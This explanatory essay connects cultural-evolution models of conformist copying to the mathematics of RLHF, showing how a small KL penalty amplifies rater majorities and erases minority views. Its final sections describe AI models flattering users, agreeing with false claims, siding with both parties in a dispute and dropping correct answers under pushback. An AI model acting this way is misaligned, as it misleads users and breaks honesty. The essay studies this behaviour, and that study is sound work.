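# Which social learning biases AI systems acquire when trained on human approval

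## Background: how people copy one another, and how approval trains a model

People learn most of what they know from other people. Biologists and psychologists use the term social learning for picking up a skill, belief or custom by watching and listening to others rather than working it out alone. People rarely copy indiscriminately. They may go along with the majority, imitate someone admired or successful, or take up whatever is easiest to remember. The field of cultural evolution, which uses mathematical tools from evolutionary biology to study how ideas and customs spread, has formal models of each of these habits. Experimenters can use these models to tell the habits apart and measure their strength.

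Chatbots also learn from people. A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text. Its developers then adjust it so that its answers score well with human raters, or with a second model that predicts the raters' verdicts. This later stage is approval training, usually done by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone whose judgement of answers is used in the training, whether a paid annotator or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. Raters reward answers they approve of, which may not be true, so approval training could plausibly give a model copying habits of its own. The model might lean towards the views most raters hold, or towards the view of whoever is asking. Finding out which of these happens requires careful definitions, because "conformity" in ordinary speech covers several different behaviours.

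### Four habits of copying

Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a review that applies cultural evolution to migration, use "bias" for any statistical departure from copying people at random. The word is not a criticism in this literature. These biases differ in what the learner attends to, and one everyday example can show all of them. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, use the grip of a ping-pong paddle. Suppose a beginner joins a club where 60% of the players hold the paddle as if shaking hands with it and the other 40% hold it like a pen.

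Content bias means favouring a variant for its own features, as when the beginner tries both grips and keeps the one that feels easier. These features need not make the variant better. A tune can spread because it is catchy, and a claim because it is familiar or easy to grasp.

Payoff bias is copying what appears to bring success. Here the beginner watches a match and adopts the grip of whoever scored more points. This is easy because the learner need not know why the winner won, but without knowing that, the learner can also copy traits that did not help. *Model 4*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, shows a useless trait spreading through nearly a whole population only because it started out alongside a useful one. The tutorial gives the example of a footballer's tattoos, which fans copy along with everything else about the player.

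With prestige bias, the beginner copies the grip of the player whom the other members already watch and imitate, whatever that grip is. A player's standing can be a fair guide to skill when skill is hard to see, and people seem to use it that way. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory work, reports that participants relied on prestige only when it was a dependable cue to success and they had no direct information about success.

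Finally, the beginner may adopt the handshake grip because it is the common one. This is conformist bias if and only if the chance of adopting it is higher than 60%.

Prestige bias and conformist bias are easy to confuse because both lead people to follow a crowd, but prestige bias leads them to copy a popular person and conformist bias a common practice. Egozi and Ram separate the two with a model in which learners choose role models one after another, influenced by how skilled each role model looks and how many learners have already chosen that person. When only the number of earlier choices matters, role models who are chosen early by chance attract more learners, and a few end up with large followings. Before anyone chooses, though, every role model has the same expected number of copiers, one each, so a common practice has no advantage over a rare one.

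### Measuring conformist bias

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the standard model of conformist bias in 1985. *Model 5*, another chapter of the same tutorial, derives it as follows. Let p be the share of the population with variant A, and let everybody else have variant B. Each learner observes three people at random, three being the smallest number that can contain a majority without being unanimous. If all three have A, the learner adopts A. If two have A, a learner who copied one of them at random would adopt A with probability 2/3; a conformist learner adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D runs from 0 (no conformist bias) to 1 (the learner always joins the majority of the three). If only one has A, the probability is 1/3 − D/3, and if none has, it is zero. Weighting each case by how often it comes up and adding the results gives the share of A in the next generation:

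p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With p = 0.6 and D = 1, the strongest conformity the model allows, the added term is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so p′ = 0.648. One round therefore raises the share from 60% to about 65%, and the next four rounds raise it to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. With D = 0 the share stays at 60%. For any positive D, whichever variant starts in the majority eventually takes over the whole population. An exactly even split stays even, but any small deviation from it grows.

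The equation has a limitation that matters for fitting data. Three observations give a poor idea of what the majority is when the population divides almost evenly, so the curve cannot be steep there. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that real individuals can be surprisingly good at detecting a narrow majority, and that the equation covers only a small part of the possible S-shaped responses. Researchers who fit models to experiments therefore often use a power form instead:

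P(A) = p^θ / (p^θ + (1 − p)^θ)

*A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* (Tump, Deffner and colleagues, 2023) calls θ the conformity exponent. At θ = 1 the learner adopts A with probability p, which is proportional copying, the neutral baseline. At θ = 2 a share of 60% gives a probability of 69%. An exponent of about 1.5 gives the 64.8% above, which was the ceiling of the older equation; the power form has no such ceiling. The formula is equivalent to raising the odds in favour of A, which are 1.5 to 1 at a 60% share, to the power θ. With more than two variants, each share is raised to the power θ and divided by the sum of all the raised shares. If four grips had shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and θ were 2, the leading grip would attract 57% of learners although most of the club does not use it.

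Following the majority is therefore not in itself evidence of conformist bias. In Kunst and Mesoudi's example, a person who enters a society where 60% of people use chopsticks, and who has a 60% chance of using them, is copying without bias but will still side with the majority more often than not. So will somebody with an exponent of 0.5, who adopts the 60% variant with a probability of 55%. By the formal definition that person is an anti-conformist, because the minority variant gets more than its share. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* describes conformist transmission as a subset of copy-the-majority rules. The distinction matters because proportional copying preserves whatever mix of opinions a population starts with, while even an exponent of 1.1 eventually eliminates the minority.

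A move towards the majority is not enough to show conformist bias. People usually have a view of their own, and models for experiments give it a separate weight. In the version that Tump and colleagues describe, the probability of a choice is (1 − σ) times the probability that the person would make it alone, plus σ times the probability given by social copying. For example, a player might choose the handshake grip 30% of the time when alone, give equal weight to private and social information, and copy proportionally in a club where 60% use that grip. This player would choose it 45% of the time, a shift of fifteen points towards the majority without any conformist bias.

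The weight and the exponent also behave differently in practice. In *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020) had 200 people play a farming game in groups of four. Players chose among four crops whose yields they had to discover, and some moved between groups every few rounds. Newcomers relied heavily on what the others planted at first and quickly came to rely on it less, but the copying they still did remained conformist. Recording only how often people changed their minds would not have revealed this difference.

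*The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) reports conformist bias in most participants, though the result depends somewhat on how the bias is measured. Participants judged which of several lines was longest, saw the real choices of the others in the room, and judged again. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the responses and scored people by its steepness. On that score, 97% of the 74 participants were conformist in one experiment and 91% in the other, after adjusting for noise that the experimenters had added to the social information. But with only two lines to choose from, a participant who saw 80% of the others pick a line had just a 59% chance of switching to it, well below the 80% expected from copying in proportion. Participants had already looked at the lines, so they kept to their own judgment until the majority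 was large, then switched abruptly. With six lines, people are less sure of what they see and an 80% majority is much less likely to arise by accident, and the chance of switching rose to more than 99%. A raw percentage therefore means little without an estimate of what the same person would have answered alone.

Uniformity in a group is even weaker evidence of conformist bias. Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling (2017), in *Social learning may lead to population level conformity*, show mathematically that a population can drift towards uniform behaviour even when each member learns from one role model at a time and so cannot follow a majority. In Dubois (2026), *The illusion of conformity*, simulated animals do not copy at all. Each adjusts how boldly it explores by trial and error, keeping whatever yields the highest payoff. Their groups nearly always converged, and on average 28% of them settled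 on the group's own initial average, which an observer would readily have taken for conformity. Conversely, Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, finds that when learners weigh both popularity and payoff, proportional copying can look like a preference for rare behaviour. These theoretical results do not show how often such confusion occurs in nature, but they are reason enough to measure how learners respond when the share of the group showing a behaviour is varied, before attributing conformist bias to them.

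### Conformity in Asch's sense

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity. He asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, a task on which, Dubois notes, people working alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch placed each subject among actors who unanimously gave the same wrong answer, and subjects often gave it too. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the result with five actors per group and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for accuracy lowered it to 25%. When the groups discussed a political statement instead, 38% of answers conformed.

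Conformity here means abandoning one's own judgement under group pressure. Asch's experiment provides almost no evidence about conformist bias, because the visible majority is 100%. Under the power form, a learner who relied on social information alone would join that majority with certainty whether θ were 1 or 10, so the experiment cannot distinguish a conformist copier from a proportional one. It does show that people give some weight to others even against the evidence of their eyes, or at least that they will say what others say. The effect of payment suggests that part of this conformity is in what people say rather than what they believe. Kunst and Mesoudi add that social psychologists have mostly studied momentary changes in behaviour, whereas cultural evolution concerns what people adopt and keep.

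### How approval trains a model

Many theorists have treated copying habits as fixed rules of thumb. Recent experiments suggest that people also learn them through reward, which makes the human case more like that of a chatbot. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, had participants choose repeatedly between coloured squares while seeing what others chose. For some participants, the majority's choice was usually the rewarded one; for others, the minority's was. Everyone then chose between two new squares that were rewarded equally often. On the first such trial, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second. Participants had applied what they learned about majorities to squares they had never seen. This finding is about people, and it shows only that a learner who adjusts to reward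 can acquire a copying rule nobody gave it. Whether approval training has this effect depends on what raters reward and how the training uses their judgments.

The process starts from a model that can already answer questions, usually because developers have trained it on sample answers as well as on general text. This is the reference model. It first produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The prompt might be a question about how a beginner should hold a ping-pong paddle, with one answer recommending the handshake grip and the other the pen grip. Over many raters, the fraction who prefer one answer to the other is its preference share. We again write this as p because it also measures how much support a variant has, though the population now consists of raters.

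The second step turns these choices into scores. Developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual way of connecting numbers to choices goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who proposed it in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then the probability that a rater prefers A is

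P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted split between raters depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero means an even split, and a wider gap means a more lopsided one. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters prefer the handshake answer, and there are enough ratings, the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For a 90% preference, it is about 2.2.

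This step pools the raters' judgments. A 60% share can arise because six raters in ten firmly favour one answer and four firmly favour the other, or because all ten are nearly indifferent and lean slightly the same way. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same gap in both cases, and the standard version has no term for who the rater was. Raters also see only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the reward model has to score the rest by their resemblance to the ones that won. Any trait that tends to accompany winning answers can therefore be rewarded, much as people copied the footballer's tattoos.

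In the third step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this would go wrong. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people rated, and a model under strong optimisation tends to find peculiar answers that score well and that no rater would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The training maximises

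average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. If the reference model recommended the two grips equally often and the trained model recommends the handshake grip 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or about 0.02. The same shift raises the average reward by a tenth of the gap of 0.41, or about 0.04. This gain exceeds the penalty of about 0.02 when β = 1, but not the penalty of about 0.08 when β = 4. A small β thus means strong optimisation for approval. (Some papers use β for the reciprocal, so that a large value means strong optimisation.) For conformist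 bias, it matters how far a small β can move a model beyond the preference share it started from.

One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model, but it usually keeps both the Bradley-Terry assumption and the tie to the reference model. The training objective has no separate term for truth in any variant. Truth affects the outcome through the reference model, which may already tend to give the right answer, and through raters, to the extent that they recognise a right answer and prefer it.

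### What a trained model might come to match

When a trained model gives a popular answer, it might be matching any of three different things. Most confusion on the subject comes from treating them as one.

The model might be matching the majority of its raters. In that case the influence comes from past ratings that the user never sees, and the model will give much the same answer to everybody. We can compare how often it gives the answer with the share of raters who preferred it, allowing for how often the reference model already gave it. If the reference model was evenly divided and 60% of raters preferred the handshake answer, then giving that answer 60% of the time would be equivalent to proportional copying. Giving it 95% of the time would be the counterpart of conformist bias, though the pattern would come from optimisation rather than from the model looking at a sample of people and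 siding with most of them.

The model might instead be matching the user it is talking to. For example, a game of ping-pong has gone to 11 points since 2001, when the sport's governing body lowered it from 21. If a user says that a game goes to 21 and the model agrees, that is sycophancy, which means endorsing the user's stated or implied view when the evidence calls for correction. If the model first answers 11 but drops the answer because the user objects, that is capitulation. Neither requires a majority, so a user with a very rare opinion would get the same deference. The model resembles Asch's subject, who gives up a judgement under pressure, more than the conformist learner, who responds to how common a view is.

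Or the model might be matching a majority described in its prompt, as when a user writes that eight out of ten club members say 21. This case is closest to the laboratory experiments on people. A researcher can change eight to six or three, compare the model's answers with those it gives when the prompt describes no majority, and estimate an exponent. Telling the model that everyone at the club says 21 would be less informative, for the same reason that Asch's unanimous groups are less informative.

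An ordinary conversation seldom separates the influence of the raters, the user and the majority. If most raters knew that a ping-pong game goes to 11, and the user and the club both believe it, the model could answer 11 because of any of them, or because it knows the rules. A useful test has these sources give different answers. If the user says 11 and the prompt reports that most of the club says 21, a switch to 21 suggests that the model is following the described majority, because neither the user's belief nor the raters' would explain it.

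The influences can also give rise to one another. If most raters like to hear their own opinion confirmed, the majority will approve of a model that agrees with whoever is asking, and a model that has learned this preference will voice minority opinions to minority users. Deference to a described majority could come entirely from the text on which the model first trained, in which people often cite what most others think as a reason. Finding this deference in a finished chatbot therefore does not show that training on approval caused it.

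## How pooled ratings turn a majority into near-certainty

Approval training maximises average reward minus β times the drift from the reference model. When there are only two possible answers, it follows that the one most raters prefer usually gets a far larger share of the model's output than it had of the raters' votes.

### From a vote to a probability

Take the two paddle grips again. Let a be the probability that the reference model recommends the handshake grip, q the probability that the trained model does, and g the gap between the reward scores of the two answers. Training can change only q, and it looks for the value that maximises

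q g − β [ q ln(q/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)) ]

The first term is the reward gained from recommending the handshake grip, and the bracket is the KL divergence from the reference model. At the maximum, the reward from a slightly higher q exactly cancels the extra penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(a/(1 − a)) + g/β

A reward model that has learned the raters' split exactly has a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the preference share of the handshake answer. Substituting this and removing the logarithms gives

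q/(1 − q) = a/(1 − a) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The trained model's odds are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, with the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same result in a more compact form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β)

In this version, π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, p is the share of raters who prefer y, and ∝ means that the values must be rescaled to sum to one. The result applies to both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) because they have the same optimum.

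If the reference model is evenly divided, its odds are 1 and the formula reduces to the power form of conformist copying, with a conformity exponent θ = 1/β. A model trained at β = 1 copies its raters proportionally, while a smaller β makes it conformist by the formal definition and a larger β makes it anti-conformist. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which gives exponents between 10 and 100.

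In their example, 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1. The raters' odds are 4 to 1, and 4 to the tenth power is a little over a million. The trained model gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time, and the answer that one rater in five preferred comes up about once in a million tries. Other values follow from the same formula, again with an evenly divided reference model:

| Raters who prefer the answer | Output at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
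|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In the older Boyd-Richerson model, at its strongest setting, a variant that starts at 60% takes five generations to reach 97%. One round of approval training at β = 0.1 raises a 60% share slightly higher than that. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to several answers, provided that a single set of scores can describe the raters' choices, so an answer can dominate without a majority. If four grips had 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of first choices, a model trained at β = 0.1 would recommend the leading one 99.7% of the time.

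θ = 1/β holds exactly only under two conditions. First, the reward scores must be on the log-odds scale that the Bradley-Terry model produces. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who rescales the scores also changes the exponent. Second, training must reach the optimum, and in practice it may stop well before that.

### When the reference model resists

Reference models are seldom evenly divided. Suppose one learned mostly from text by pen-grip players and recommends the handshake grip only 1% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer the handshake answer. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 become about 58. Multiplying by the reference model's odds of 1 to 99 gives 0.58, or a probability of about 37%, so the trained model still gives the other answer more often. At β = 0.05, the raters' odds become about 3,300, and the probability rises to 97%.

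The same raters and the same starting model can therefore produce opposite results, depending on β. The change comes at a β of about 0.088, which a developer might pass while adjusting the setting for unrelated reasons. A larger majority has a much stronger effect. If 80% of raters preferred the handshake answer, the model would give it 99.99% of the time even at β = 0.1.

The reference model's initial preferences can also outweigh those of the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which training leaves minority preferences with practically no share of the output. Its main example does not depend on a small β. At β = 1, training from an evenly divided reference model would reproduce the raters' split, but training from a lopsided one skews the result toward the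 answer that model already favored. If the reference model gives one answer 99% of the time and only 40% of raters prefer that answer, the trained model still gives it 98.5% of the time. This kind of collapse does not come from conformity to the raters, since most of them preferred the other answer.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. Under the reference model, one response was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so a longer response is usually far less probable than a shorter one.

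This means that the experiment measures imbalance between particular wordings, which is not the same as imbalance between opinions. A model can express one opinion in thousands of ways, each of them improbable. Amplification does carry over to opinions, however, if raters reward the opinion itself. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, consider a case in which every response on one side of a question scores at least Δ higher than every response on the other. Training then multiplies the odds in favour of the first side by at least e^(Δ/β), however many wordings each side has. (Their own β is the reciprocal of the one used here.)

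Stopping training early keeps the model closer to where it began. Xiao and colleagues point out that this reduces the distortion but cannot remove it, because training still moves the model towards a distorted target.

### One reward model for a divided population

So far p has been a single number, but raters often fall into groups that want different things. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for this case. They divide the raters into groups, each with its own pattern of preferences and its own share η of the ratings. A single reward model trained on all the ratings ends up fitting the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by those shares. For any one group, the distance between the pooled reward model and the one that would suit the group is at least

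ε (1 − η) / (4D)

ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are compared with those of the other groups, and D is a limit on the size of the features from which the reward model computes its scores. The bound increases as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. A second bound concerns the trained model, and measures how much worse the group fares than it would with a model trained for it alone. This shortfall has a minimum that also grows as β falls, in proportion to 1/β². The "impossibility" is that a distinctive group always loses something, and more ratings of the same kind would not help.

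In a first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to write film reviews. Four fifths of the preference data favoured positive reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. With a single reward model, the trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short, even though a review can be both. A second version used a separate reward model for each group and trained the language model to improve results for whichever group was worst served. This version satisfied both preferences.

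A larger experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The researchers varied the ratio between two groups with different tastes and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With equal groups, the model was right about 67% of the time for one and 70% for the other. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%. Accuracy for the larger group stayed at about 72%.

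The reward model already largely favoured the majority before any optimisation against it, and most of this damage occurred at a ratio of only two to one. The derivation above assumes instead that the reward model records the raters' split accurately and that training exaggerates it afterwards. The experiment used simulated raters whose tastes were chosen to differ, so it provides little evidence of how divided real rater pools are.

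### What trained models do

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of language models with the public. It put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had gone through RLHF and typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even on contentious subjects where people in any one political group disagree. Its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates, and it put nearly all its probability on approving of Joe Biden.

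The result was a worse match with the public. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers, text-davinci-003 scored 0.71 against political moderates, while davinci, an OpenAI model not trained on human feedback, scored 0.79. Santurkar and colleagues caution that such figures describe the views a model reflects, and that models do not have opinions of their own. Training on feedback did not always have this effect, as a tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, behaved much like the untuned ones.

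These models are old, but research on newer ones also finds a loss of variety. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested how well models reproduce survey answers from different countries. It found that general post-training, which is everything developers do after the initial training on text, including approval training, removed half the spread of the answers and made them barely more accurate. Answers for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations kept between 70% and 87% of their spread, while answers for Nigeria kept 11%. On one question, the model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average Kenyan answer was 3.44 on a ten-point scale.

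*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B before and after post-training. Each version answered 200 questions ten times, and the researchers grouped answers that shared much of their wording. The base version averaged 9.3 groups per question and the post-trained version 3.6. The post-trained version gave essentially the same answer all ten times on 28.5% of questions, up from 1%. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so they mostly had correct answers. A narrower range of answers to such questions might be an improvement, and it is not evidence about questions on which opinion is divided.

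A model that produces only one view may still have information about the others. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds that post-trained models are better than base models at estimating how opinion divides in a population when a researcher asks for the distribution directly, but worse at producing varied answers when sampled repeatedly. Post-training evidently made the models' answers less varied without removing their information about the disagreement.

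None of these comparisons shows that pooled ratings caused the narrowing. Post-training usually includes training on sample answers as well as on approval, and comparing only the first and last versions of a model cannot separate their effects. Outsiders also rarely know how the raters divided. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose views OpenAI's models reflected resembled the crowdworkers described in a paper on an earlier OpenAI model, but they could not establish a connection because OpenAI had not published its production data. *Emulate or Estimate?* raises another possibility, that post-training gives the model a single assistant character whose views replace the many in the original text.

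A controlled experiment by Dierking and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one from each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of three models towards each end of six dimensions, then tested them on questions left out of training. The favoured side came to dominate the models' answers in every case, even when the starting model had leaned the other way. This also happened on new topics and in free-form answers, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions.

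The models also became harder to steer. Before training, they could answer from either side when told to. During training, they increasingly gave the favoured answer regardless of the instruction, and a weaker KL penalty made this worse under both RLHF and DPO. On most questions where steering failed, they also failed to recognise which answer belonged to the other side. A little extra training on recognition alone raised both recognition and steerability in one model from near zero to over 90%, and largely preserved its new default. This suggests that the two abilities are closely linked, but does not show that losing one caused the loss of the other.

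This experiment confirms that stronger optimisation produces more one-sided models, but it does not directly test the exponent. In most runs the training data unanimously favoured one side, so there was no 60% majority to amplify. The same narrowing also occurred when the researchers trained models on the preferred answers with no reward and no KL penalty, so a one-sided model is not proof of approval training. Researchers could measure the exponent by training copies of one model on ratings split 55 to 45, 60 to 40 and so on, and comparing how often each copy gave the majority answer.

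### Giving the minority its share back

The KL penalty discourages answers that are improbable under the reference model and favours spreading probability over many answers. Ordinary training gives both effects the same weight, β, so a developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from its raters also removes most of the incentive for variety.

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives variety a weight of its own, α. The training then maximises

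average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. The optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) p^(1/α)

The conformity exponent is now 1/α, and setting α equal to β gives ordinary training again. At α = 1, with an evenly divided reference model, an answer that 80% of raters prefer makes up 80% of the output. A lopsided reference model still has some influence, but much less. In the earlier case, where the reference model gave the handshake answer 1% of the time and 60% of raters preferred it, a model trained with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give that answer 49% of the time.

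Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. It produced a wider range of stances than ordinary DPO on 60 political statements, with 32 responses to each. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way of making output more random, widened the range about as much but filled some responses with gibberish. The new method also lost quality when α was set too high, and it worked best well below α = 1. The political test used an α of 0.2, which means an exponent of 5. That softens the amplification but leaves the output far from proportional. In theory, a 60% majority would still get 88% of the output and an 80% majority 99.9%.

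Xiao and colleagues ask which penalty would make the output match the raters' split exactly. They prove that it must be an entropy bonus with a weight of one and no reference model, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. They call this preference matching. In the notation of Soft Preference Learning, it is the case α = 1 and β = 0.

But without a reference model, nothing keeps the output readable. OPT-1.3B trained this way scored over 2,300 on perplexity, a measure on which fluent text scores low, while ordinary RLHF scored about 7. Nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense, and reward models aren't trained to score them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied preference matching only to responses that were reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the trained model's pairwise preferences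 and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. In the Llama experiment, responses also became more than twice as long and their measured entropy fell, so the closer match did not make the text more varied.

Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer has to decide how often each view should appear. One language model identifies prompts that touch on a disputed dimension, and another judges where each response stands on it. Training then penalises departures from the chosen mix on those prompts only. In theory, the result is a compromise between the chosen mix and the one ordinary RLHF would produce, and stronger optimisation alone does not eliminate any view included in the chosen mix. In two preliminary trials, the method moved the balance of views on one dimension towards the target while the model learned to favour one side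 of another dimension.

Proportional output also has a drawback for individual users. If users divide 80 to 20, as the raters did, and the model voices the two views in that proportion without knowing who is asking, users would hear the view they prefer 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always gave the majority view would please 80% of them. Proportional output preserves a range of views across many conversations, but members of the minority hear the view they prefer only 20% of the time. To give it to them reliably, the model has to respond to information about the user, so a loss of steerability matters more to them than a one-sided default.

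### How far the comparison with conformity holds

Unlike a person who copies the majority, the model never observes how common a view is. During training it receives scores, and the raters' split affects it only through the gap between those scores. The exponent θ results from a setting chosen by a developer and does not measure a disposition to side with majorities, because the model has none. It describes only how a given split among raters leads to a given split in answers.

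That meets the formal definition of conformist bias, but it is not enough to apply findings about human psychology to trained models. For example, the derivation gives no reason to expect that a model would follow majorities more readily on harder questions, as people did in the line-judging experiments. It also does not imply that the model will defer to a majority described in its prompt, because the exponent is fixed before any user writes a prompt.

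A more serious difficulty is that p is the share of raters who preferred an answer, which may be quite different from the share who believed it. Most raters might play with the handshake grip and still choose the pen-grip answer because it was clearer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a choice between two answers doesn't record the rater's reason or the strength of the preference. They studied what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views.

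Approval training therefore amplifies whatever led raters to prefer an answer. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms between which raters are nearly indifferent. A slight preference for one is enough for the optimal model to use it almost every time, even though the choice expresses no belief. To conclude that training has amplified a majority belief, researchers would need pairs of answers that differ in the view expressed and in little else.

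Some disagreement among raters is also error, and in those cases amplification helps. Suppose that everyone would prefer the correct answer on reflection, but tired or hurried raters pick it only 60% of the time. A proportional model would reproduce their mistakes in 40% of its answers. At β = 0.1 the trained model would make them less than 2% of the time, much as a majority vote cancels out individual slips. Slocum and colleagues accept this point. In one of the data sets they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and the paper cites work attributing much of that to noise. Their mathematics results also support the point. On easy school problems, ordinary DPO was right on the first attempt 34% of the time, against 24% for a mild setting of their method. The model trained with their method, which gives more varied answers, did better only on hard problems with many attempts, solving 58%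 within 128 tries against 49% for DPO.

Other disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers wrongly treat it as noise, and gives the example of 60% of raters who like direct answers and 40% who like careful qualifications. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people asked for what others rejected, both in how human-like a model should be and in how strict its safeguards should be. A 60% preference share looks the same in the ratings whether it comes from careless raters or from a divided public. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for proportional output only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Repeated ratings would help identify those prompts, because a rater who chooses differently the second time was probably unsure, while two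 groups who each repeat their choice probably disagree.

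## How a model learns to agree with the person asking

Raters judge an answer together with its prompt, and people often reveal their views in their questions. If a user writes that a ping-pong game surely goes to 21 points, raters have to choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The share of raters who prefer each answer can depend on the user's view as well as on the facts. The reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn this dependence, and training amplifies it like any other preference.

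Agreeing with the person asking is a different habit from siding with the majority. Suppose two club members ask which paddle grip is better, and one mentions liking the handshake grip and the other the pen grip. The raters have no favourite grip, but 55% of them prefer whichever answer agrees with the member who asked. If the reference model recommends each grip half the time, training at β = 0.1 produces a model that recommends each member's preferred grip 88% of the time. A member who states no preference still gets each recommendation half the time, so testing the model only with neutral questions would not reveal the bias.

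The only majority here is among the raters, most of whom prefer agreement. They need not share the user's opinion. They may prefer an answer that supports the user because it seems kinder or more helpful.

Finished chatbots sometimes support both sides of a dispute. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for flattery in personal advice, gives a model the same moral conflict as told by each party. The 11 models tested affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases on average, telling both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short project for a course, found less of this in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers. Neither study shows that training on human approval caused the behavior.

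### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when approval training makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so the formulas that follow are converted.)

The simplest case has only two possible answers. A user mistakenly believes that a game goes to 21, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time. Among raters, 55% prefer the agreeing answer and 45% prefer the correction, so the odds in favor of agreeing are about 1.22 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives about 7.4. Multiplying by the reference model's odds of 30 to 70 gives 3.2, so the trained model agrees with the mistake about 76% of the time.

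If one rater in ten had changed sides, so that 55% preferred the correction, the model's rate of agreement with this user would have fallen from about 75% to about 5%. The strength of optimisation matters as much. With the original 55% preference for agreement, the rate would rise only to 34% at β = 1, but to 96% at β = 0.05.

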